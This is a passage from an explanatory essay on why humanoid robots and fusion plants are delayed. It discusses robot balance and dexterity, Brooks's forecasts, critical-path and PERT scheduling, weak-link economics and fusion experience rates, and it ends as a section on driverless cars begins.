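The classic method of keeping a two-legged robot upright is over fifty years old and tracks a single point on the ground, the zero-moment point. At this point, gravity and the robot's own acceleration together have no tendency to tip it over. While the point stays under the sole, the foot stays flat. When it reaches the edge of the sole, the robot begins to tip and must take a step or fall. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as one mass at a constant height, the position of the point is

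p = x − (h / g) × a

where x is the horizontal position of the mass, h its height, a its horizontal acceleration and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the mass is 80 centimetres up, above the middle of a foot 25 centimetres long. The point reaches the edge of the foot when the robot accelerates at about 1.5 metres per second squared. If it needs to brake harder than that after a shove, it has to step.

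A controller can do this with a few measurements, such as joint angles, body tilt and the forces in the soles. The floor rarely changes unexpectedly. Companies now seem to add reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Engineers can do most of this training in simulation, where repeated falls don't damage a robot.

Hands have a harder job, because every object is different and many of them bend, slip or disappear behind the fingers that hold them. A good hand needs several things that robots mostly lack:

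- Touch. A human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson, a Swedish researcher, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.
- Fast control of force. An object that slips freely from a grip falls half a centimetre in about 32 milliseconds, roughly the time between two frames of ordinary video. A hand that relied on such a camera would notice too late, so it has to feel the slip and tighten within a few milliseconds.
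- Small, durable motors and joints. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers with the strength and lifetime that industry needs. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s.
- Data. People had been recording speech, pictures and text for decades before anyone used them to train AI. They have no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

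### Brooks's case against the current robots

Brooks thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. When he wrote his essay, Tesla and Figure both planned to teach robots mainly from video of people using their hands. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Brooks also doubts the usual aim of the training, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

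He accepts that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But he argues that in all three cases engineers first converted the raw signal into a form based on how people hear, see or write, and that nobody yet knows how to do that for touch. He thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

Readers raised good objections in the comments under the essay. A robotics researcher was more impressed by how fast the woman with numb fingertips adapted. After a lifetime of relying on touch, she worked out a new method in only about 20 seconds. His group has built robot hands from soft materials that manipulate objects robustly without any sensing. Another reader recalled that sceptics used to say a machine could never master language from text alone, because it had no access to the things that words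 refer to, but language models then more or less did so. The same reader conceded that there is no collection of hand movements to learn from comparable to the text on the internet, which may be the crucial difference.

Brooks also worries about falls. Today's robots keep their balance with powerful motors that push hard whenever the robot wobbles, so when it falls, its stiff metal legs may be moving fast. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Full-size robots are more dangerous than small ones when they fall, because doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its weight by eight and doubles the height its body falls from. The energy of the fall therefore goes up about sixteen times. An emergency stop button, which industrial robots must have, is not much help, because a balancing robot may fall over when someone cuts its power.

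Companies have responded with lighter robots, such as 1X's, which weighs about 30 kilograms. Brooks replies that such a robot is too weak to help an old person out of bed, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a human-shaped machine in the home. Agility instead keeps its robots physically separate from workers. A commenter who appears to work there called 24 months a conservative estimate of the time until a robot could safely leave its enclosure, but Brooks told him not to expect it that soon.

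### Brooks's own forecasts

Brooks has graded his own dated forecasts every year since 2018. His latest review is on his blog, as is *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. In 2018 he wrote that a robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. He now counts that forecast as correct, eighteen months early, because nobody has solidly demonstrated even one of the tasks. He says the same about robots that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door.

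His wrong forecasts have mostly been too optimistic. He expected space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, but they are not. He also expected a city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now says that forecast is in grave danger. His forecast that dexterous robot hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040 is still open, as is his newer forecast that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

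Brooks's record is a little less impressive than it sounds. Many of his forecasts have the form "no earlier than 2028", which is correct if the robot arrives in 2028 or at any later date. These forecasts show that he was right to doubt the optimists, but they don't help much in predicting when the robots will come. He also runs a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes for money with the people he criticises. And he admits that he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years. That growth shows that complicated hardware can sometimes scale up quickly.

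Some of his complaints seem overstated. In January 2026 he listed twelve problems with humanoids, including that they had demonstrated no practical work and that their batteries lasted minutes. By then, Figure's robots had spent months loading parts at BMW, and 1X and Boston Dynamics advertise four hours of battery life.

### The builders' reply

The builders' best argument is that machine learning has already worked for controlling legs, and that they are only beginning to apply it to hands. Their main tool is the robot foundation model, a large neural network trained first on images and text and then on recordings of robots at work. It converts camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. The builders hope that a model trained on pictures of thousands of cups will be able to handle a cup that no robot has ever picked up.

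To make the recordings, the builders rely heavily on teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by hand or with a headset. A worker repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and the network learns to imitate it. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, credits this method with tasks like folding towels, but estimates its precision at only one to three centimetres. According to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the December meeting, Tesla is building an "Optimus Academy" where robots will start from human data and then practise tasks in simulation and in the real world. Robots sold for data collection also help to fill the gap that Brooks describes.

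The hardware is improving too. Figure's current robot has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that respond to a force of three grams, so at least one of the companies that Brooks accused of ignoring touch has started to add touch sensors. Unitree's $13,500 robot already costs less than the $20,000 to $30,000 that Tesla hopes to charge. Brooks doubts that prices can keep falling as they did for computer chips, because there is a limit to how small a machine that lifts real loads can be. He guesses at a fourfold reduction at most, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

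Published tests partly support the builders' claims. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. After training on recordings from about a hundred other places, its model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes, which is good evidence that these models can cope with unfamiliar rooms. Later that year the company let a newer model learn from its own mistakes, which more than doubled its output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

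Longer chores are much harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a simulated home and supplied 200 recorded demonstrations of each. The winning entry scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

The home-tidying robots and the simulated robot had wheels, the robots that learned from their mistakes were stationary, and all of them had simple two-fingered grippers. Their success would fit Brooks's prediction that the useful robots called "humanoids" over the next fifteen years will often have wheels and grippers. It is weaker evidence that walking, five-fingered robots will succeed, which are what most of the investment is meant to produce.

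### A demonstration and an eight-hour shift

A company filming a demonstration can choose the room, the objects and the best attempt. It can also have a hidden operator control the robot. A teleoperated robot like this can be useful, but it still needs a worker. In December 2025, an Optimus fell backwards at an event in Miami, and the way its hands moved started an argument about whether someone was controlling it remotely. Brooks says that companies show videos of robots handling objects on their own, but that the robots he has seen demonstrated in person were all teleoperated.

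On a shift, the robot has to repeat the task at a steady pace with whatever parts arrive. A robot working at the pace of Figure's robots at BMW would load 576 parts in eight hours. A 95% success rate, which would look excellent on film, would mean about 29 failures per shift, or one every 17 minutes. If a worker needed five minutes to sort out each one, the robot would take up almost two and a half hours of that worker's day. At 99% there would be about six failures per shift, and at 99.9% roughly one every two shifts. These figures don't include breakdowns, and a robot has many parts that can break.

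Physical Intelligence has begun to test for this kind of endurance, and had a robot make espresso for 13 hours. Factory robots have run for much longer. Sawyer, a robot from Brooks's old company, has one arm, no legs and no human-like hand. It worked in an Oregon factory until late 2025 and had logged 35,236 hours when it shut down, about 28 times the total for Figure's trial at BMW.

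## The critical-path argument: the slowest necessary chain sets the date

The Sawyer robot needed at least four years to log its 35,236 hours, since a year has fewer than 8,800 hours. Spending money on more robots wouldn't have produced one with four years of wear any sooner. The critical-path argument is that fusion and humanoid robots are late because developing them takes long chains of steps like this, each of which has to wait for the one before.

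The arithmetic comes from project planning, and it shows why planners can promise dates that are much too early even when all their estimates are right.

### Finding the longest chain

In late 1956 the chemical company du Pont began to investigate whether computers could help it plan large engineering projects. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, described the method that came out of this. A planner lists every job, how long it takes and which other jobs it has to wait for. Where several chains of jobs lead to the same point, work beyond that point can begin only when the slowest chain is done. In symbols,

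t(j) = max [t(i) + d(i, j)]

where t(j) is the earliest date at which the project can reach point j, d(i, j) is the duration of the job that leads from point i to point j, and the maximum covers all the jobs that end at j. The project starts at t = 0, and the planner works forward from there.

The table applies this to an invented plan for a small fusion plant.

| Step | Years | Waits for | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Spare years |
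|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a neutron source | 5 | Nothing | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Test wall materials in it | 4 | Neutron source | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Develop the fuel system | 7 | Nothing | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Build the turbine hall | 3 | Nothing | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Assemble the plant | 3 | All of the above | 9 | 12 | 0 |

The steps with no spare time form the critical path, which takes 12 years. If engineers develop the fuel system in four years instead of seven, the plant still takes 12. If they build the neutron source in two years instead of five, assembly can start after seven years rather than nine, and the plant is ready in 10. Finishing the source three years sooner brings the plant forward by only two years because the fuel system is now on the critical path. Faster materials tests would then make no difference unless the fuel system was also developed faster.

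Du Pont first tried the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. The project depended on 156 deliveries, of which seven were critical, and the company's ordinary schedulers had overlooked three of the seven. Kelley and Walker calculated that du Pont could finish two months earlier at no extra cost, and two months earlier still by spending 1% more on the right jobs. Du Pont did not run the project on Kelley and Walker's schedule, so these estimates were not tested.

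### When nobody knows how long a step will take

Du Pont's engineers had experience of construction and could estimate most durations reasonably well. The US Navy had much less to go on when it developed Polaris, a nuclear missile for submarines. Malcolm and colleagues (1959), in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, presented the Navy's method, PERT, in which the engineers responsible for each step estimated its duration and the planners expressed the estimates as probabilities. In the usual version, an engineer gives an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration, and the planner calculates the average as

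(optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6

A step that could take two years, will probably take four and might take twelve gets an average of five.

PERT planners then found the path with the longest average duration and used it to date the whole project. Ray Fulkerson, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, pointed out in 1962 that this gives an optimistic date. *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling* (Möhring, 2012) gives a short proof. The project always takes at least as long as the path the planner chose, because it has to wait for that path, and it takes longer whenever another path is slower. So unless one path is always the slowest, the average finishing date is later than the planner's date, by an amount called merge bias.

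Merge bias grows with the number of branches. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of two branches that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. Both will be on time in 36% of cases, and with a third such branch, all three will be on time in 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery had to wait for 57 converging tasks, although a management review of the ship listed a single risk. If each task had had a 99% chance of being on time, independently of the others, the chance of all of them being on time would still have been only 56%.

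*The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables* (Clark, 1961) gives formulas for the average duration of the slowest branch when durations follow a bell curve. If a project needs two independent branches that each take ten years on average, with a standard deviation of four, it will take 12.3 years on average. A branch can also add delay when it isn't on the longest path in the plan. If one of the two branches takes only seven years on average, the project will still average 11.1 years, while a planner who looked only at the longest path would forecast ten.

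When the durations of steps are uncertain, a project has no single definite critical path, and each step has some probability of turning out to be on it. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (MacCrimmon and Ryavec, 1964) explored this idea while examining PERT's errors. PERT's optimistic bias is worst when a project has several parallel branches of similar length and very uncertain durations. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project of this kind, in which a manager relying on PERT would have thought the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor.

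### Five subsystems in parallel

New machines often need several subsystems that are developed in parallel. Suppose a machine needs five, and each has a 50% chance of being ready within 10 years. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are ready by then is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so the machine will probably take longer than 10 years.

A better date depends on how widely the durations vary. Suppose they are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve and that a team is as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, each team has about a two-thirds chance of taking between 6 and 16.5 years. If F(t) is the chance that one subsystem is ready by year t, the chance for all five is F(t)^5. For that to reach 50%, F(t) has to be 0.5^(1/5), or 87%. On a bell curve,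 87% lies 1.13 standard deviations above the middle, so the median date for the machine is

10 × e^(0.5 × 1.13) ≈ 17.6 years

The same calculation gives about 21 years for ten subsystems. Although no team has made a mistake or been too hopeful, the machine will probably arrive many years after the date each team would have given for its own part.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because teams on the same project share a budget, suppliers and managers. *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) represents this by multiplying all the durations in a project by a shared random factor. Subsystems then tend to be late together, which reduces the extra wait for the slowest one. The table shows how this changes the example.

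| Assumption | Median date, five subsystems | Median date, ten subsystems |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.6 years | 21.2 years |
| Correlation of 0.5 (in the logarithms) | 15.0 years | 17.2 years |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 12.0 years | 12.8 years |
| Perfect correlation | 10 years | 10 years |
| Independent, but with wider variation | 25.6 years | 34.8 years |

A moderate correlation does less to prevent long delays. With five independent subsystems, the machine has a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 27.7 years, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers that threshold only to about 26 years.

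The last row of the table uses a standard deviation about as large as the average, which is typical of activity times in the real-project data that Trietsch and Baker cite. In the example above, it is only about half the average. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because their data describe single activities in ordinary projects. A subsystem consists of many activities, so some of the variation should cancel out.

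Correlation has the opposite effect on steps that follow one another, making their total duration less predictable. If a chain has a hundred equal, independent steps, each with a standard deviation as large as its average, delays and early finishes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 10% of its average. If all the variation comes from a shared factor, nothing cancels and the figure is 100%. A planner who wrongly assumes independence will exaggerate the merge bias but be far too confident about the length of each chain.

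Merge bias is only part of the reason real projects finish late. For nine completed projects, Trietsch and Baker calculated the dates that PERT would have given a 90% chance of being met. Eight of the projects would have missed them. The test treated all the activities as one long chain, so merging cannot have contributed, and the main cause was optimistic estimates. This tendency to underestimate one's own work, called the planning fallacy, adds to the effects in the table.

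### What a plan for a new technology leaves out

All these calculations require a complete list of steps. In a new field, the list is usually incomplete, and most missing steps make the real path longer than planned.

The most obvious gap is a step nobody knows about yet. Spitzer's plan, for example, did not include learning to control instabilities. For humanoid robots, one such step could be finding a way to record touch and play it back, if Brooks is right that video is not enough.

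Lenfle and Loch (2010), in *Lost Roots*, argue that the famous engineering projects of the 1940s and 1950s could not have started with a complete list of steps, because they set out to do things that were impossible at the time. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, scientists realised in the spring of 1944 that their gun-type design would not work with plutonium. They switched to an implosion design that a second group had been developing as a backup. Unexpected steps can also help a project. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes the same paper on thermal diffusion, a newly discovered process that made a combination of processes succeed by slightly enriching the uranium before it went into the other plants. Lenfle and Loch chose projects that succeeded, so a forecaster can't use their cases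 to estimate how often surprises make projects fail.

#### Steps that need an earlier machine

Some steps cannot begin until another machine exists. In fusion, the clearest case is testing the reactor wall. Engineers have based their materials standards on tests with neutrons from fission reactors, which do not fully match conditions in a fusion plant. A working fusion plant would be the ideal place to test a wall, but its designers would need the results before they could build it.

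Europe hopes to break this circle with IFMIF-DONES, a facility near Granada, Spain, that will make suitable neutrons by firing a beam of deuterium nuclei at liquid lithium. Tony Donné, as programme manager of the European research consortium EUROfusion, said developing and testing materials was "on the critical path" to fusion electricity.

Construction formally began in March 2023. In September 2026, workers were preparing the ground for the main building, according to Europa Press' *Comienzan en Escúzar (Granada) las obras del edificio que acogerá el acelerador*. Europa Press' *El Ayuntamiento de Escúzar (Granada) concede licencia de obras para el edificio* reports that the building should be ready for the most advanced components at the end of 2029. Engineers then have to install the accelerator, get it working and wait for the damage to accumulate.

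Physicists measure this damage in displacements per atom, the average number of times neutrons have knocked each atom out of place. A presentation by Królas (2024) gives the facility's targets as 20 displacements per atom in 2.5 years, for a sample volume about the size of a mug, and 50 in 3.5 years for a third of that volume. Even if installation took no time, the larger dose would not be complete before the middle of 2033. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the results are fundamental to building DEMO, Europe's planned demonstration plant. Extra money might speed up construction, but the samples would still have to spend years in the beam.

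The blanket that breeds tritium has the same kind of problem. *Overview of the DONES Programme* (Cara, 2026) says IFMIF-DONES will help with some of the technology. But a full test needs a burning plasma that bombards the blanket with neutrons roughly as a power plant would, and ITER won't begin its tritium experiments until 2039. SPARC could achieve a burning plasma years earlier if it meets its target, although a short burn would not show whether a blanket can keep working for years.

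Robot makers face a milder version of this problem, because they can't measure reliability in the field until they have robots there. Suppose engineers want to be 95% confident that a robot averages at least 2,000 hours between random breakdowns. They need about 6,000 hours without a breakdown, which a hundred robots can complete by running for 60 hours each. But this test would miss a finger joint that always wears out after 2,000 hours, because no joint would have run for more than 60. To find the fault, at least one robot has to run for 2,000 hours, which takes nearly three months of continuous operation.

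Home use adds a circular dependency. Engineers need robots in family homes to fully learn how they cope with stairs and toddlers, but they have to learn much of this before they can responsibly put robots there.

Robot makers can still complete this loop in months, while fusion researchers have waited decades for the next big machine. Companies shipped around 20,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so a shortage of machines to learn from is becoming a weaker explanation for their delay. The critical path seems to explain more of the delay in fusion than in robotics.

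#### Rework

A failed test can send engineers back to a step they thought they had finished. The critical path method cannot represent this, because the arrows in Kelley and Walker's diagrams always lead from an earlier point to a later one.

Rework makes merge bias worse, because it gives every branch a small chance of being extremely late. Suppose each attempt to design, build and test a part takes two years and has an even chance of success. A plan that assumes the first attempt will succeed allows two years, but the part takes four years on average, and one part in eight takes more than six. If the machine needs three such parts, and separate teams develop them in parallel, the last one takes 6.3 years on average, more than three times the planned duration.

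ITER's three-year repair and the rebuilding of JT-60 were rework of this kind. If a robot's finger joint wore out, the 2,000-hour test would have to start over with the new design.

### The limits of the argument

A critical-path calculation is only as good as its list of steps and their estimated durations. When Du Pont altered the design of its chemical plant and decided to do most of the subcontracted work itself, about 40% of the plan changed. The team updated it with a tenth of the original effort because they knew what the new jobs were. Planners of a fusion plant can't yet list every step, because some of the steps depend on unfinished research.

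When the durations are guesses, the finishing date is a guess too. If the materials tests in the invented fusion plan might take anything from four to twenty years, the plant will take between 12 and 28 years, a range so wide that the calculation adds almost nothing. As a forecast, Holdren's essay for the Belfer Center has the same weakness. He names the missing steps and says that together they are not much easier than breakeven, but he does not say how long any of them will take. His bet against commercial fusion before 2050 is an expert's judgement that cannot be derived from his list of steps.

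The method also gives the earliest possible date, assuming that enough people and equipment are available. In one case that Kelley and Walker describe, a schedule required 27 mechanics when the company had eight, and allowing for the shortage made the critical path about 20% longer.

The opposite error is to treat a step as necessary when only a particular design requires it. Commonwealth hopes to have a power plant on the grid in the early 2030s, probably before IFMIF-DONES has finished irradiating its first samples to high levels of damage. A company in that position could build with the data it has and replace the walls as they wear out. It would be starting one step before finishing the previous one, and accepting that it might have to redo some work. Holdren is wary of such shortcuts because he thinks companies in a hurry to sell electricity could commit the field to dead-end designs.

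A real path can also become shorter, as it did when magnets improved. In a tokamak, the fusion power from a given volume of plasma rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, provided the plasma's pressure can rise along with the field's. Doubling the field then gives about sixteen times the power, so a machine with much stronger magnets can be much smaller. That let SPARC's designers do without a machine the size of ITER, and a large part of the old chain dropped out. (Finding another route like this is the main hope of people who think money can remove a bottleneck.)

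Planners in the 1990s could not have put this saving in their schedules, and it applies only to part of the chain. A compact reactor that produces as much power as a large one sends its neutrons through a smaller area of wall, which damages the wall faster. If SPARC works, Commonwealth may finish the plasma physics early, and materials may then become its critical path.

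## The weakest-link argument: one poor component limits the whole

A company can complete every step on its critical path and still build a machine that nobody wants, because one part works badly. The weakest-link argument is that parts like this cause delays. It covers at least three claims, each with its own formula: small flaws multiply, plenty of one input can't make up for a shortage of another, and the most interconnected part of a design improves the slowest.

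### Small flaws multiply

Most products need many tasks to go right. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave each task a quality, q, which is the share of the product's full value that survives the task on average. A q of 0.95 can mean that a worker always takes 5% off the value, or that he does the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. If mistakes in different tasks are independent, the expected value of a product with n tasks is

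value = full value × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With 20 tasks at 99% each, the product keeps 82% of its full value. At 95% each, it keeps only 36%, less than half as much. This calculation leaves out the amount of capital, which Kremer's complete formula includes.

The product's share of its full value can never exceed the quality of its worst task. If one task is at 50%, the product is worth at most half its full value, however good the others are. But the others still matter. In a product with 20 tasks, if the other tasks are all at 95%, the product keeps only 19% of its value, and perfecting them would raise this to 50%. A 1% improvement in the quality of any task raises the value by 1%, so the weakest task is special mainly because it has the most room to improve.

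Kremer also assumed that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Firms with good workers then gain the most from hiring another good worker, so skilled people end up working together, and small differences in skill between countries can lead to large differences in income. When tasks follow one another, a mistake near the end wastes more work than one near the start. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands.

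Engineers can sometimes get round the assumption about quantity by adding spare parts. If a machine needs only one of two independent parts, and each works 95% of the time, at least one will work 99.75% of the time. A machine that needs 20 such pairs works 95% of the time, compared with 36% for one that relies on 20 single parts. This fails if the same cause can disable both parts in a pair. The joints of Challenger's boosters had backup O-rings, but the cold had stiffened those too.

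Many kinds of work also tolerate errors better than a shuttle launch does. Collins's *O-ring and foolproof sectors* describes a later version of the model, developed by the economist Garett Jones, that applies Kremer's formula to only part of the economy.

### Plenty of one input, too little of another

Kremer's formula is about quality. Economists have a different one for quantities, the constant-elasticity production function, which they can use to ask what happens when one input becomes very plentiful and another stays scarce. For two inputs, A and B, it is

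Y = [s × A^η + (1 − s) × B^η]^(1/η)

where Y is output. All three quantities are measured relative to today, so they start at 1, and s is the share of total cost that goes on A today. The number η determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − η). An elasticity of 0.5 means that when A becomes 1% cheaper relative to B, firms use about 0.5% more A for each unit of B.

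An elasticity of 0.5 corresponds to η = −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / [s/A + (1 − s)/B]

If B stays at 1 while A grows without limit, the term s/A shrinks to zero and output approaches 1/(1 − s). If A accounts for half of today's costs, an unlimited supply of it can only double output. If it accounts for a tenth, output rises by at most 11%.

For any elasticity σ below 1, the ceiling is [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows output for several elasticities when A starts with half the costs.

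| Elasticity | 10 times as much A | 100 times as much A | Unlimited A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0, the inputs have to come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and any extra A is wasted. At 1, the formula becomes Y = A^s × B^(1 − s). Output can then grow without limit as A increases, but in this example it takes 100 times as much A to get ten times the output. Above 1, a firm could produce something without any B.

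In the table, output can at most double with an elasticity of 0.5 but can grow up to sixteenfold with 0.8, although both count as weak links. Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling may be too high to matter for decades. The elasticity can also change, because engineers redesign products to use less of whatever is scarce.

In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Jones (2010) used this formula to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. Instructions for making socks are of little use to a factory that can't get knitting machines, spare parts, thread or reliable electricity. The lower the elasticity, the more the worst input limits output. If a factory needs ten equally important inputs and has enough of nine but only 10% of what it needs of the last, it produces 79% of its full output when the elasticity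 is 1, 53% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 0.

Jones found that the effects of weak links often turned out smaller than one might expect, because firms can partly substitute one input for another. He still concluded that they matter for development, especially since shortages spread. Poor electricity supply makes construction more expensive, for example, and that makes it harder to build new dams. (An elasticity below 1 is also the main reason for slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model of AI.)

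### The most entangled part

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) examines why some technologies get cheaper faster than others. In its model, a technology consists of components that each have a cost, and changing one component also changes d − 1 others that depend on it. For instance, a stronger motor may need a bigger battery and a stiffer frame. An inventor picks a component at random, gives it and its dependents new random costs, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls.

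Improvement is much less likely when several components have to change together. Suppose a component's new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every component is already down to 0.1. A random change to a single independent component has a 1 in 10 chance of being an improvement. That chance falls to 1 in 50 if two components have to change together, about 1 in 220 for three, and about 1 in 3,800 for five.

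Over many attempts, the cost falls in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component and equals 1 in the example above. Nobody can count attempts directly, so economists usually substitute cumulative production. The formula then means that a technology has to double its cumulative production γd times to halve its cost. With γ = 1 and independent components, every doubling halves the cost. With d = 3 each doubling lowers it by 21%, close to the typical value in historical studies, and with d = 10 by only 7%.

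The number of components does not affect a machine's long-run rate of improvement. A machine with a thousand parts starts improving later than one with ten, but it eventually improves just as fast if each part affects the same number of others.

In most real designs, some components are more entangled than others. An inventor can make a component cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. Some components have no easy route. As the rest get cheaper, these stubborn ones account for more and more of the total cost, until the worst of them sets the rate for the whole technology. To include this, McNerney and colleagues replaced d in the formula with the design complexity,

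d* = maxᵢ [minⱼ dⱼ]

Here dⱼ is the number of components that change when the inventor changes component j. The minimum is taken over every j that affects component i, including i itself, and the maximum over all components of the technology.

In simulations of seven-component designs, progress was fairly smooth when four components were equally bad. When one was much worse than the rest, costs hardly moved for long periods and then dropped suddenly. A forecaster who extrapolated from a flat period would have been much too pessimistic.

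In McNerney and colleagues' model, a bad component only keeps the product expensive, rather than ruining it as it can in Kremer's. The model assumes that inventors try changes at random, learn nothing from earlier attempts and never redesign the connections between components. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes this model and its predecessors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing their idea by counting the dependencies in real designs and comparing the counts with how fast each technology had become cheaper. They expected γ to be a problem, because it also affects the rate and is hard to measure separately.

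### How fast fusion plants could get cheaper

An experience rate is the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time cumulative installed capacity doubles. Fusion has no installed capacity, so nobody can measure its rate. In a 2026 paper in Nature Energy, Lingxi Tang of ETH Zurich and colleagues estimated the rate from the expected characteristics of fusion plants.

The researchers looked at three traits that tend to go with slow cost declines: large units, complex designs and the need to customize each plant, according to Developments Today's *A new warning for fusion's future economics*. They used decades of research on innovation and interviews with experts to link these traits to the measured rates of existing technologies, according to the blog Live in the Future. They concluded that fusion's rate of cost decline would be 2 to 8%, depending on the type of reactor, with magnetic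 and laser fusion near the bottom of the range. Existing models often assume 8 to 20%, according to a summary on Pulse Augur. Tang told the engineering news site IET that the 2 to 8% range was the first for fusion backed by evidence.

The rates for existing technologies in the table come from Developments Today. The other columns follow by arithmetic.

| Technology | Experience rate | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Cost after ten doublings |
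|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 23% | 2.7 | 7% of the original |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 20% | 3.1 | 11% |
| Onshore wind | 12% | 5.4 | 28% |
| Fusion, as often assumed | 8 to 20% | 3.1 to 8.3 | 11 to 43% |
| Fusion, Tang and colleagues | 2 to 8% | 8.3 to 34 | 43 to 82% |
| Nuclear fission | 2% | 34 | 82% |

Ten doublings would take the industry from one plant to about a thousand of the same size. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Scaling from research to reality* states the company's goal of having thousands of plants on the grid by 2050. If each doubling cut the cost of a plant by 2%, the thousandth would still cost more than four fifths as much as the first.

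In McNerney and colleagues' model, the number of doublings needed to halve the cost equals γd*, where γ is how hard components are to improve and d* is the number of components in the worst bottleneck. If γ were the same for every technology, the worst bottleneck would involve about three components in a solar module and between 8 and 34 in a fusion plant. This is only an illustration, because unit size and customization, two of the traits that Tang and colleagues used, could also explain fusion's low estimated learning rate. A factory that makes millions of identical panels gets far more practice than a company that builds a few enormous plants, each adapted to its site. The low estimate is therefore consistent with the model but is only weak evidence for it.

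#### Objections to the estimate

Egemen Kolemen, a fusion researcher at Princeton, objected that pessimists had made the same mistake about solar power, according to Live in the Future. Many forecasters did underestimate solar. But solar modules are small, fairly simple and nearly identical, so forecasters who looked at these traits should have expected the modules to get cheaper quickly.

A better objection is that the traits can change. Commonwealth wants to mass-manufacture its plants, and a standard design with smaller units would move fusion closer to the technologies that improved fast. (The company's list of energy technologies that have already scaled up includes fission, which is not the most encouraging example.)

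The fission rate is uncertain. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) cites historical rates of 2 to 15%, depending on country and reactor design, and some programmes in which costs rose. If fission is the closest comparison for fusion, the range for fusion should perhaps be wider at both ends.

Böhnlein and colleagues mostly support the low estimate, however. They collected cost data from 56 fusion studies published between 1975 and 2024 and calculated the experience rates that the projections implied. For magnetic fusion, the average projected construction cost was $12,592 per kilowatt for the first plant and $6,086 for the tenth. Getting from one to the other takes 3.3 doublings at nearly 20% each. At Tang's rates, the tenth plant would cost between about $9,500 and $11,800. The team considers the implied rates infeasible in view of fission's record. (They also credit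 Tang with a feasible range of 8 to 20%, which seems to be a mix-up with the range that Tang's team was criticizing.)

Their implied rate of 30% for laser fusion is much less reliable. None of the studies gave a cost for the first laser plant, so the team took the figure for magnetic fusion and added about 30%. Two very expensive outliers, one of them ITER, raise that magnetic figure, and without them the implied rate would be lower.

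All these rates describe what happens after the first plant is running, so they can't explain why there isn't one yet. A low rate also matters less if the first plant is cheap, and nobody knows what it will cost.

### Driverless cars and rare failures

Self-driving cars are a better test of whether a weak link can delay a product, because they drove well most of the time long before companies could safely remove the driver.

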